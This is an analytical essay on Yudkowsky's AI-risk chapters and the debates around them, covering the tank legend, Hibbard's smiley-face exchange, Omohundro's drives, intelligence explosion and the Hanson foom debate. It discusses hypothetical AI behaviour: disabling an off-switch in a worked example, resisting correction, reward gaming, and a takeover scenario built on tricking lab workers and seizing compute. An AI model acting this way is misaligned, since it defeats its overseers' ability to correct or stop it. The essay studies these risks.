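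Yudkowsky also uses the covers of old science-fiction magazines as an example. On them, insect-like aliens carry off women in torn dresses. The artist probably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. He treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, although it depends on the mind of whoever is looking at her. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this mistake the "mind projection fallacy". In a passage missing from the printed book, Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that advanced aliens would discover that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer themselves to prefer it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want this change, so the artist is still giving the aliens his own human taste, now as their reason for changing.

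The chapter then describes a map of all possible minds. A tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger circle around it contains all life on Earth, and the rest of the map contains possible minds that no living thing has ever had. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, because people and petunias share some of the molecular machinery in their cells.

A large space of possible minds does not by itself make a humanlike AI improbable, because engineers do not pick designs at random. They build for human customers and may train a system on human writing, as the developers of today's language models do. The map of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human motives, but Yudkowsky gives no way to estimate how often real engineering would produce them.

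### Intelligence as an optimization process

If people cannot predict an AI by consulting their own feelings, Yudkowsky suggests looking at where a process ends up. When a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, the visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot foresee a strong opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can still foresee losing.

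An optimization process needs no consciousness or feelings. Natural selection, for example, produces wings without any mind to plan them. Yudkowsky measures the power of such a process by how small a target it can hit among all possible outcomes. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla, only a tiny fraction would make a working car, so whoever designed the car must have searched very effectively. The design does not have to be the best possible, since faster and safer cars could exist.

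Yudkowsky fears that people will make a mistake about AI that biologists once made about evolution. Before the 1960s, many biologists expected natural selection to produce benign results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. Their predictions failed because selection does not start from a benign result and work out how to reach it. Someone who expects an AI to be benevolent without knowing its design is adding a hopeful detail to a forecast. That makes the forecast less probable, just as adding an earthquake to the forecast of a flood does in the biases chapter.

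The size of the target, however, depends on what counts as acceptable. If a good future has to satisfy a long list of human values, it is a small target, like a working car. A future in which a machine pursues some odd goal and leaves people alone is a much larger target. To show that an indifferent machine is dangerous, Yudkowsky must also explain why it would interfere with people. The definition also assumes that a system steers towards the same target in all circumstances, as the friend does on the way to the airport, but a system could be very capable at many separate tasks without having a single target.

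Yudkowsky argues that engineers need to understand only the AI they choose to build. Predicting every possible AI would be impossible, since a theorem he credits to Rice (1953) rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program computes, even whether it performs multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer can design one bridge to hold a 30-ton vehicle, with a margin for error, without knowing whether bridges in general would.

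He contrasts this with alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but not why their recipe should turn lead into gold rather than into water. He likens early enthusiasm for neural networks to alchemy, a comparison that looks less apt now that the leading AI systems are built on them. He worries that researchers might assemble an intelligent system from parts that happen to work, without understanding the whole, and assume it will be friendly. He adds that ignorance about how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as the builders know they are ignorant.

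### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy is Yudkowsky's name for the error of inferring what a machine will do from what it could do. An example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument lacks a reason why the superintelligence would have the goal of baking them.

He uses this point against both pessimists and optimists. A pessimist who says people should not build an AI because it could overwhelm all human resistance is assuming, without saying so, that it would choose to. An optimist who wants to build one because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives is also assuming that it would choose to do so. Finally, he applies the point to the prediction that machines will do every job better than people and leave them with nothing to do except starve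 or watch television. An AI that could write all the music might have goals that lead it to leave composing to people.

The fallacy makes these arguments incomplete, but their conclusions may still be true. An AI might well develop medicines if its builders succeeded in giving it that goal. Yudkowsky also admits that dividing a mind into capabilities and motives is a human way of looking at it, which is useful but may not match how an AI works inside. If the process that makes a system capable also shapes its goals, learning about its capabilities could tell us something about its goals, and vice versa. He does not pursue this possibility, which could count for or against his conclusion.

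### Whether a machine would rewrite its own goals

People often tell Yudkowsky that Friendly AI is impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. He answers that this argument commits the cheesecake fallacy, because an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily have a motive to do so. He compares this to his own case, saying he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently does not want people to die.

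An agent considering new goals can only use its current goals to compare the future in which it adopts them with the future in which it does not. A future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones, so the agent has a reason to refuse the change. If an AI decides to stop being friendly, its builders have already failed by the time it forms that intention. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any design whose safety depends on denying the AI access to its own code.

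This is a good answer to the claim that self-modification makes friendliness impossible, but it covers only deliberate changes by an agent with clear goals. Some smokers who wish they did not want cigarettes would gladly take a pill that removed the desire, and an AI with vague or conflicting goals might similarly change some of its goals. The argument also does not cover changes that come from outside, such as further training. An AI would have the same reason to keep bad goals as good ones, so it might resist correction if its builders discovered a mistake.

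A machine might also change its goals by accident while improving its code. Yudkowsky suggests that mathematical proof could prevent this. Chip designers in 2006 were already proving that designs with 155 million interdependent parts would work. They guided a theorem-proving program through the main steps, and a simpler program checked each step. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI might therefore both invent a better design for itself and prove that the new design would preserve its old goals.

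He only suggests this, though he mentions related work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Even a perfect proof would only show that the new program kept the goal as written, including any mistakes in it.

Yudkowsky does not claim to have shown that Friendly AI is achievable. He argues that calling it impossible in theory means making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are kind. He thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

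### Philosophical failure and the example of communism

Yudkowsky describes two ways an attempt to build a Friendly AI could fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone. In a technical failure, they misunderstand their own code, and the AI does something they did not intend. He notes that the line between the two is thin and that both can happen together.

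Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism. Many nineteenth-century communists were honest, intelligent idealists who had no Soviet Union to learn from and expected communism to give workers shorter hours, more wealth and happier lives. Yudkowsky stresses that people who cause enormous disasters need not be evil or unusually stupid. Readers who believe otherwise will see that they are neither and conclude that they could never cause one. He says the same mistake would be possible with libertarianism or any other system that its supporters love.

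In decision theory terms, the idealists combined a value judgement with a factual belief. They judged that it would be good for people to be happier and less poor, and they believed that communism would make them so. An AI whose only goal was to make people better off could discover that the belief was false and change its plans. If its builders had instead programmed in communism, which was only a means to that goal, the AI could make the same discovery and keep pursuing communism.

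Yudkowsky also imagines that Charles Babbage, the Victorian pioneer of computing, had lived before Copernicus and built a general AI. Its programmers would have believed that the Sun went round the Earth, but the AI could still have found out the truth if they had taught it to reason from evidence instead of fixing the answer in advance. Similarly, a chess programmer writes a search for winning moves, because a program that only repeated its maker's moves could never play better than its maker.

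The advice to program ends instead of means is sensible, but it works best when people agree on the ends. The idealists' goal of making people happy raises the questions of what counts as happiness and whether it is acceptable to limit some people's freedom to make others happy. More evidence about a policy's effects cannot settle these questions. Yudkowsky had addressed this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

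### Technical failure and the story of the tanks

The chapter's best-known example of technical failure involves a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its output matches a set of examples. In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. It sorted every test photograph correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

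Testing a program on examples it has not seen is the usual way to check that it has learned more than a list of answers. In the story, this check misses the mistake because both halves of the collection have the same flaw. Examples alone cannot rule out such mistakes. For instance, a black-and-white picture of three by three pixels has 2^9, or 512, possible versions. If a trainer labels 100 of them "tank" or "no tank", there are 2^412 ways (a 125-digit number) to label the rest, all consistent with the trainer's examples. Which one the program arrives at depends on how it learns as well as on what the trainer meant.

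Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen searched for one and, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, concludes that the incident probably never happened. The versions Branwen collected, which date from the early 1990s to 2017, contradict one another. The tanks appear on cloudy days in Yudkowsky's version but on sunny days in a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI. In other versions, the network distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones, or morning shadows from afternoon shadows. In the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, the laboratory had developed the two rolls of film differently. The Dreyfuses called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he repeated the story in a book the same year.

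Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did real research of this kind in 1962 and 1963, when they worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. He did not mention a failure, either then or in the paper he published with N. C. Randall in 1964. In preliminary work, the team also removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the system to rely on the weather. O'Connor (2022) found from declassified documents that American intelligence also had a secret project, from 1963 to 1966, to make the Perceptron, an early neural network, useful to people who interpreted photographs.

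The computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested how the legend began. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. A speaker described how a network could detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin pointed out that the picture with the tanks was sunny and the one without them was cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

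Jeff Kaufman gives another reason for doubt in *Detecting Tanks*. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to correct the story. Fredkin is recalling something from long ago, and his account seems to have no independent confirmation, but it fits the evidence well. People probably retold his suggestion about what might have gone wrong as if it had actually happened.

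The chapter's only case of a trained network going wrong is therefore almost certainly fictional, though the kind of error it describes is real. Minsky, for example, described a friend in Italy whose Perceptron learned to distinguish chorales by Bach from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and guessed that the machine was using the notes in one corner of the page, where the two sets happened to differ, and his friend confirmed it. The error only made that machine useless, whereas Yudkowsky's argument also requires a powerful system to have such a mistaken category as its goal.

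### Bill Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Yudkowsky took his example of that further step from *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and wanted to make them safe. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead to give machines emotions, above all an unconditional love of people.

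The plan began with fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. Making people happy would reinforce a machine's behaviour, and making them unhappy would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values.

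The AI chapter's quotation of the proposal ends here. In the next sentences of the original, Hibbard adds health and wealth to the things the machines should value. He also warns against reducing their values to one number, such as average happiness, because this might reward a machine for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model is a mother who values each child and gives the most help where it is most needed, and he wants machines to have no interests of their own. The shortened quotation makes him look less careful than he was. However, his cautions are about how to weigh happiness, so they do not affect Yudkowsky's main objection, which is about how the machine recognises it.

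Suppose builders train a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then use its output as the goal of a more powerful AI. While the AI is weak, it can cause smiles only by doing what people want, so the design seems to work. Later it may be able to rearrange matter on a huge scale. If the network also classifies a tiny picture of a smile as a smile, the AI could get the highest score by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. By then it would be more intelligent than its makers and could resist correction.

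In June 2006, Hibbard objected that the chapter confused a general framework with one algorithm. The framework he meant was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns reward. It does not require a network like the one in the tank story. He also thought that anyone who could build a superintelligence could build a recognition system better than any human's, which tiny pictures would not fool. In a reply he posted online, Hibbard said Yudkowsky had assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth.

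He also objected that the chapter criticised an idea he had given up. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. A separate process would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the problem applied generally to learning from examples, and that Hibbard had offered no algorithm that avoided it. He would have liked to use AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as a clearer case, but explaining it would have taken too much space. He saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's two proposals and thought the older paragraph was easier for outsiders to follow. Yudkowsky described the passage as coming from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but Hibbard's article is presented as a column and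 a summary of a book draft, and it appeared in a computer graphics periodical.

Hibbard wrote back to Yudkowsky the next day and asked him to choose between two claims. If reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, Yudkowsky should say so in the chapter and quote a better-known advocate. If it could produce intelligence but not friendliness, he should prove this in general or at least attack a strong version of the idea. In the version Hibbard supplied, the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count a death as the worst possible unhappiness, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people. It would also model what made each person happy over the long term and how people affected one another.

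Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, and even a simple program can tell that two pictures differ. But detecting a difference does not determine which pictures belong in the category that earns reward.

Yudkowsky imagined training data with three human smiles marked as good examples and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad ones. Later the AI encounters new human smiles, smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" fit the training data equally well, and the new pictures have no labels to show which rule the builders meant. More computing power does not supply that information. He thought the 2004 proposal had the same weakness, because a machine rewarded by human agreement might make tiny loudspeakers that chirped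 "Yes! Good job!" He dismissed Hibbard's stronger version as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Yudkowsky had the better argument on the central point. Hibbard's contradiction disappears once one separates what an AI knows from what it aims at. An AI could know that its makers meant human smiles and still pursue smiley faces, if those were what its fixed values rewarded. This applies especially to the 2001 plan, in which simple machines learned the categories and builders then froze them. But Yudkowsky showed only that the examples allow the bad rule, and a good learning method might still favour the right one. His reasoning supports the question he asked in the chapter, whether the galaxy would end up full of smiley faces, much better than it supports the claim in his email of 6 June that Hibbard's plan would destroy the world.

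Hibbard's complaint about fairness was stronger. Yudkowsky added the footnote he had promised, and in the August 2006 draft he told readers that a newer proposal had replaced the one he quoted. The printed footnote cites both sides and describes the newer proposal, but it no longer mentions that Hibbard had abandoned the old one.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake in his plan. An AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and the researcher Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and said his admission made the argument about smiley faces moot.

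The mistake Hibbard admitted is close to one that the AI chapter describes. Yudkowsky argues there that an AI would do what its makers meant only if they programmed it to, and that they could get this wrong. If they defined "what we meant" as whatever left the programmers most satisfied with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmers' brains to make them satisfied. Hibbard never accepted the example of the smiley faces, but by 2012 he agreed that a machine could maximise his measure of human welfare in a way that nobody wanted.

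### Steve Omohundro's drives and the indifferent machine

In the AI chapter's most famous sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Inferring that an AI would do this because it could is what Yudkowsky himself calls the cheesecake fallacy. Even an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system would need a reason to do so. It would have one if more matter always helped it achieve its goal, such as making as many smiley faces as possible, but it might not if it could achieve its goal quickly and be done.

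The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a more general reason in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that even a chess-playing robot could become dangerous without careful design. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system would have unless its builders counteracted them. Such a system would tend to improve itself, act as a rational agent with consistent preferences, protect its goals from change and its measure of success from corruption, avoid destruction, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. These tendencies are useful for achieving almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess could win more games with more computing power, and could win none if it were switched off.

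An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a machine values only completing a task, with success worth 1 and failure 0. It has a 90% chance of success if people can switch it off and a 99% chance if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch raises the expected value from 0.90 to 0.99, so a machine that simply maximises this value will do it unless there is a penalty of more than 0.09. It doesn't have to fear death or dislike people to act this way. If its builders made it count interference with the switch as a loss of 0.20, it would leave the switch alone.

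Omohundro argues that agents have reason to protect their goals, using nearly the same argument Yudkowsky makes with his pill example. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. By the agent's original goals this would be a terrible outcome, so it has good reason to guard against the change. Omohundro also allows exceptions, since an agent might deliberately adopt a goal of revenge if this would deter attackers.

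Yudkowsky tells readers not to generalise about all possible minds, which is in some tension with Omohundro's generalisations about advanced systems of any design. The two approaches are compatible if machines with very different final goals still need some of the same means. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea when he describes an AI that seeks ever more control over the physical world as a step towards its other goals, but he does not develop it into a general theory. His chapter explains why a machine might lack good goals, while Omohundro's paper explains why even a seemingly harmless goal might bring a machine into conflict with people.

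Both arguments rest on important unproved assumptions. Omohundro assumes a system that plans ahead, has fairly consistent preferences and chooses actions according to how well they serve those preferences. He argues that self-improvement would push systems towards this form because inconsistent preferences waste resources, but he does not demonstrate that every useful AI would go far in that direction. A tendency to acquire resources may also be weak or lose out to other goals, and a small advantage from having more resources does not lead an AI to seize every atom. A motive also does not give a machine the power to act on it, so Yudkowsky's case for human extinction depends on how much more capable than people an AI could become, and how quickly.

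## The 2008 chapter on AI: how fast intelligence could grow and what to do about it

Yudkowsky thinks an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and he considers this one of the most critical points about AI as an existential risk. A slow rise would give people time to notice and correct bad goals, but if the rise took only weeks, the outcome would depend on the goals the builders had already chosen.

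### How gains in intelligence could feed on themselves

His main reason is Good's feedback argument, and he calls the process recursive self-improvement. He contrasts it with human learning and natural selection, which build on their earlier results but leave the brain and the way evolution works largely unchanged. Rare innovations such as sex sped up evolution, but it still relied on blind mutation.

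He finds a second reason in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually over millions of years under fairly steady selection, but people's power over the world began to rise steeply a few tens of thousands of years ago. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its prefrontal cortex about six times. Programmers might likewise improve an AI at a steady rate and see its abilities jump. But people also gained language, writing and trade, which let them pool what they knew, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better individual brains.

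A jump might also be partly an illusion. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) writes that the range from "village idiot" to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. People notice the differences within that dot because they live among other people. An AI moving steadily up the scale would pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone still called it dumb, because it could not hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. It might then cross the entire human range in about a month.

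Yudkowsky doubts this exact story, mostly because he does not expect steady progress. The scale is also a problem. Einstein's brain and an ordinary one are nearly alike in anatomy, but engineers cannot infer from that how much work it would take to turn one into the other.

### The Chicago pile and the number k

Many people doubted that AI could improve suddenly, because AI research had been so slow. Yudkowsky answers with a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1933, when it took hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

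Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago to make the first nuclear reactor. The key number was k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942 and left rods in the pile overnight to absorb neutrons. The next day they withdrew the last rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out by another 12 inches, and the radiation kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes, with k at 1.0006, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes.

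The same arithmetic can describe an AI. Suppose each improvement triggers k more on average. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which equals 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky compares a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. The two numbers differ by only about 0.12 per cent, but by the formula, the process stops after about 1,667 improvements in the first case and never stops in the second. The physicists caused the change by adding uranium slowly and steadily, rather than adding a lot suddenly. In the same way, years of steady work on an AI might produce modest results until its improvements began to sustain themselves.

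The pile also shows how fast such a process can run. For every 100 fissions, 242 neutrons come out within about a ten-thousandth of a second, and another 1.58 come out about ten seconds later on average. The late neutrons raise the average delay to somewhat under a tenth of a second, which Yudkowsky rounds up to a tenth. Two minutes then contain 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. If the pile had reached the same k without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth over those 28 minutes, a factor of about 16,000, would have taken less than two seconds.

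Yudkowsky concludes that the speed of AI research is a poor predictor of the speed of a finished AI, just as the speed of physics research was a poor predictor of the speed of a nuclear reaction.

### What the analogy assumes

One fission is much like another, so k in a reactor stays nearly constant. But improvements to a mind may get harder to find, because researchers usually find the easy ones first. Suppose the first improvement triggers two more, but each round is half as productive as the one before. The successive rounds then contain 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.25 and 0.03 improvements, and the process dies out after about 6.3 in total, even though k started at 2. k could also rise, if every improvement made the AI better at finding the next. The analogy doesn't show which is more likely, because it doesn't explain what determines k.

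The number of improvements is also a poor measure of intelligence. If each improvement added half as much ability as the one before, an endless series would add only twice as much as the first one did.

Yudkowsky uses the late neutrons to show how much faster the pile could have gone, but they also show how a small, slow step can hold back a fast process. They make up only 0.65% of the total, but without them k would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died away, so growth had to wait for them. An AI might similarly have to wait for experiments, for the training of a new version or for factories to make chips.

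He calls the analogy loose and does not estimate k for AI. Researchers have since tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but he had no such measurements. Peter McCluskey, who commented on the draft and reviewed the book, was among those who doubted the claims about speed.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming very large jumps in intelligence. He thinks they are probable, he thinks the assumption is the cautious one, and it discourages people from building an AI they do not understand. Only the first reason is a prediction, and the other two are reasons to prepare for a jump even if it is unlikely.

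### Arrival, speed and a decisive lead

The volume's editors separate the question of when AI will reach human level from how fast it will improve afterwards, and Yudkowsky's argument about speed likewise doesn't depend on a particular date. People often conflate these two questions with a third, whether the first such system will gain a lead that nobody can overcome.

Speed and a decisive lead are more closely connected. Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs grow at the same rate and one is a week ahead. The leader is only about 1% more capable if their abilities double every year, but twice as capable if they double every week and 128 times as capable if they double every day. Fast growth turns a short lead in time into a large lead in ability, as long as the follower cannot copy, buy or steal the leader's improvements. If it can, the world might change very quickly without a single winner.

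Yudkowsky uses "first-mover effect" for the case where the future depends mainly on which mind first crosses some threshold. This assumes that the first AI across the threshold could wipe out humanity if unfriendly, and could protect humanity from later hostile AIs if friendly. In one of his examples, an AI reaches superintelligence within weeks, while no other project is close. In another, two AIs are only days apart, but the leader gains advanced manufacturing six hours earlier and disables its rival. In a third, an AI takes over the Internet's computing power to hold back other projects. He compares this to humans, who came to dominate the planet because they developed speech and technology slightly before their close relatives could.

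### From fast thought to power over matter

A decisive lead also requires a way to act on the world. Yudkowsky begins with how fast a mind could think. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. It is therefore physically possible for a mind to work like a human one but run a million times as fast. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in eight and a half hours.

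If such a mind had to wait for slow human hands to carry out its plans, Yudkowsky argues, it would use the time to find faster tools. He suggests molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things by placing individual molecules. The AI could work out how proteins fold and email DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. It could then bribe or trick someone into mixing the contents of the vials the laboratories send. The proteins would form a simple machine that could build better machines. He imagines this might take a week, which for the AI would be more than 19,000 years of thinking.

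He presents this as one imaginable path and notes that every added detail makes a story less probable. The AI could try other paths if this one failed, so the chance that some path works is higher than the chance that this one does. But the one-week timeline depends on the AI getting the design almost right by thought alone. If it needed 50 rounds of tests, and each took 72 hours, the turnaround some laboratories then advertised, the work would take 150 days however fast the AI could think.

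### Why better hardware makes the problem worse

Yudkowsky would rather ask how much understanding AI's builders will need than the more common question of how much computing power it will need, and he argues that they will need less understanding as computers improve. His extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error. Moore's Law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, therefore makes it steadily easier to build an AI without knowing how it works.

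Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why faster computers would make it easier to build a friendly AI. Failing to build any AI would do no harm, and building a friendly one would be excellent. Building an unfriendly one would be a disaster, and better hardware makes this more likely. He jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

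This would make other technologies more dangerous too. Yudkowsky imagines that a responsible group of governments develops nanotechnology and prevents every accident and attack involving it. Tiny, very powerful computers still spread around the world because they look like one of the safest uses of nanotechnology. Someone then uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force.

He does not rely on legal limits on supercomputers to prevent this, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would neither campaign for such limits nor spend much effort opposing them. Governments can look for enriched uranium and centrifuges, but computers are already in watches and dishwashers. He compares the situation to a world in which cars and ships ran on uranium before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

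The argument is convincing about carelessness, but it separates hardware from safety too sharply, since the machine-checked proofs Yudkowsky suggests for Friendly AI also need computing power. His doubts about regulation depend on how much computing an AI requires. He accepts that governments could control a few extremely expensive machines, so limits might work as long as AI needed such machines.

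### Strategies for everyone, a majority or a small group

Yudkowsky sorts proposals for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to act | When it would fit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, since a single small group could ruin it | One AI can destroy humanity, and no AI can stop people from building more |
| Majority | Most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones |
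| Local | One group with enough skill, determination and money | The first AI across a threshold decides the outcome, or one friendly AI and human institutions can hold off all the unfriendly ones |

He considers unanimous strategies unworkable. If any project could destroy the world and nobody could stop the next one, building AIs would be like dealing cards from a pack until the ace of clubs turned up. Majority strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, a lot of luck and people willing to devote their lives to them. Raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing world politics, so he usually finds local strategies the most plausible.

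Which row of the table applies to AI depends on what AI systems can do, so nobody can choose it. In the published version of the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He therefore concentrates on the difficult local task of building a friendly AI on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

He adds that this plan is safer even if he is wrong about the jumps. An AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden rise in intelligence should also stay friendly through a slow one, just as a bridge built for trucks will hold cars. If no jump comes, people can switch to making sure most AIs are friendly.

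Yudkowsky himself says, though, that a majority strategy takes decades. If a movement for laws and inspections began only once slow growth had become obvious, it might be too late, and a better design for one AI would not replace that movement. The local plan also gives every team that believes in it a reason to hurry, because each will want to build AI before its less careful rivals do. Yudkowsky does not explain how to prevent such a race from lowering everyone's standards.

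### Which technology should come first

The same three categories apply to technologies. A small group can speed one up, but slowing one down takes a majority, and stopping one usually takes everyone. Yudkowsky therefore asks in what order people should want technologies to arrive, given their limited influence.

Yudkowsky would like Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, partly because weapons tend to come before defences. Guns appeared centuries before bullet-proof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. A friendly AI could also help people deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would provide faster computers for building AI but wouldn't help make it friendly. He would also like Friendly AI to come before any dangerous technology that makes AI neither easier nor harder to build, because success with AI would help with nearly all the others.

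Smarter people would find it easier to build Friendly AI and to manage other technologies. But Yudkowsky doubts that enhancing human intelligence is necessarily safer or easier than building Friendly AI. If AI is much easier than enhancement, people may not be able to enhance human intelligence first.

Yudkowsky also wants Friendly AI because a species that faces some chance of extinction every year will eventually go extinct. To have an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to keep the annual risk below about 0.7 in a million. He points to the Cuban Missile Crisis and doubts that human institutions could ever be so reliable. He concludes that minds smarter than ours are probably both the greatest single danger and the way to escape extinction. This argument supports building Friendly AI eventually but gives little reason to hurry. If the other risks came to 0.1%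 a year, waiting 30 years would add only about a 3% chance of extinction.

His case for starting the research early is stronger. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", was for ten people to spend two months on language, creativity and self-improvement, among other topics. It did not mention safety, though Yudkowsky thinks a machine with those abilities would already need to be friendly. In 2007 he wrote that the field still did not regard this as part of the problem. Users of neural networks could not see how the networks reached their decisions, and programs that evolved by random variation did not reliably keep the goals their makers intended. He feared that researchers would perfect such methods and then have to redo three decades of work to make a friendly AI. This argument does not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence,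 because basic research takes years however fast AI later improves.

### Robin Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Robin Hanson, who had questioned the draft in 2006, debated the matter at length with Yudkowsky in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities.

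Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought that computer copies of human brains would probably come before directly programmed AI. He gave a less than 1% chance that a single programmed AI would suddenly go from almost no power to overwhelming power, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

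Hanson also expected fast change. He saw history as a series of growth modes, in which the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each made growth much faster. From this pattern he estimated that after the next transition the world economy would double in a week to a month. Even monthly doubling would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in a year. The two men disagreed less about speed than about whether one AI could keep the gains to itself.

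Hanson expected the gains to spread because the gains from farming and industry had spread. Knowledge leaked from one competitor to another, producers shared standards, and firms needed one another's goods. He admitted that gains had not always spread, since the form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated all others. But he thought information now leaked much more easily.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of about 1,000. His team had a long head start with some of the most important tools of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need "thousands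 of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky called comparing Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI a "flabbergasting notion". Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own thought processes. For the same reason, he did not trust Hanson's growth modes to continue. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, so replacing them with better minds that ran a million times as fast ought to change the trend. Hanson himself gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that his historical pattern would not roughly continue.

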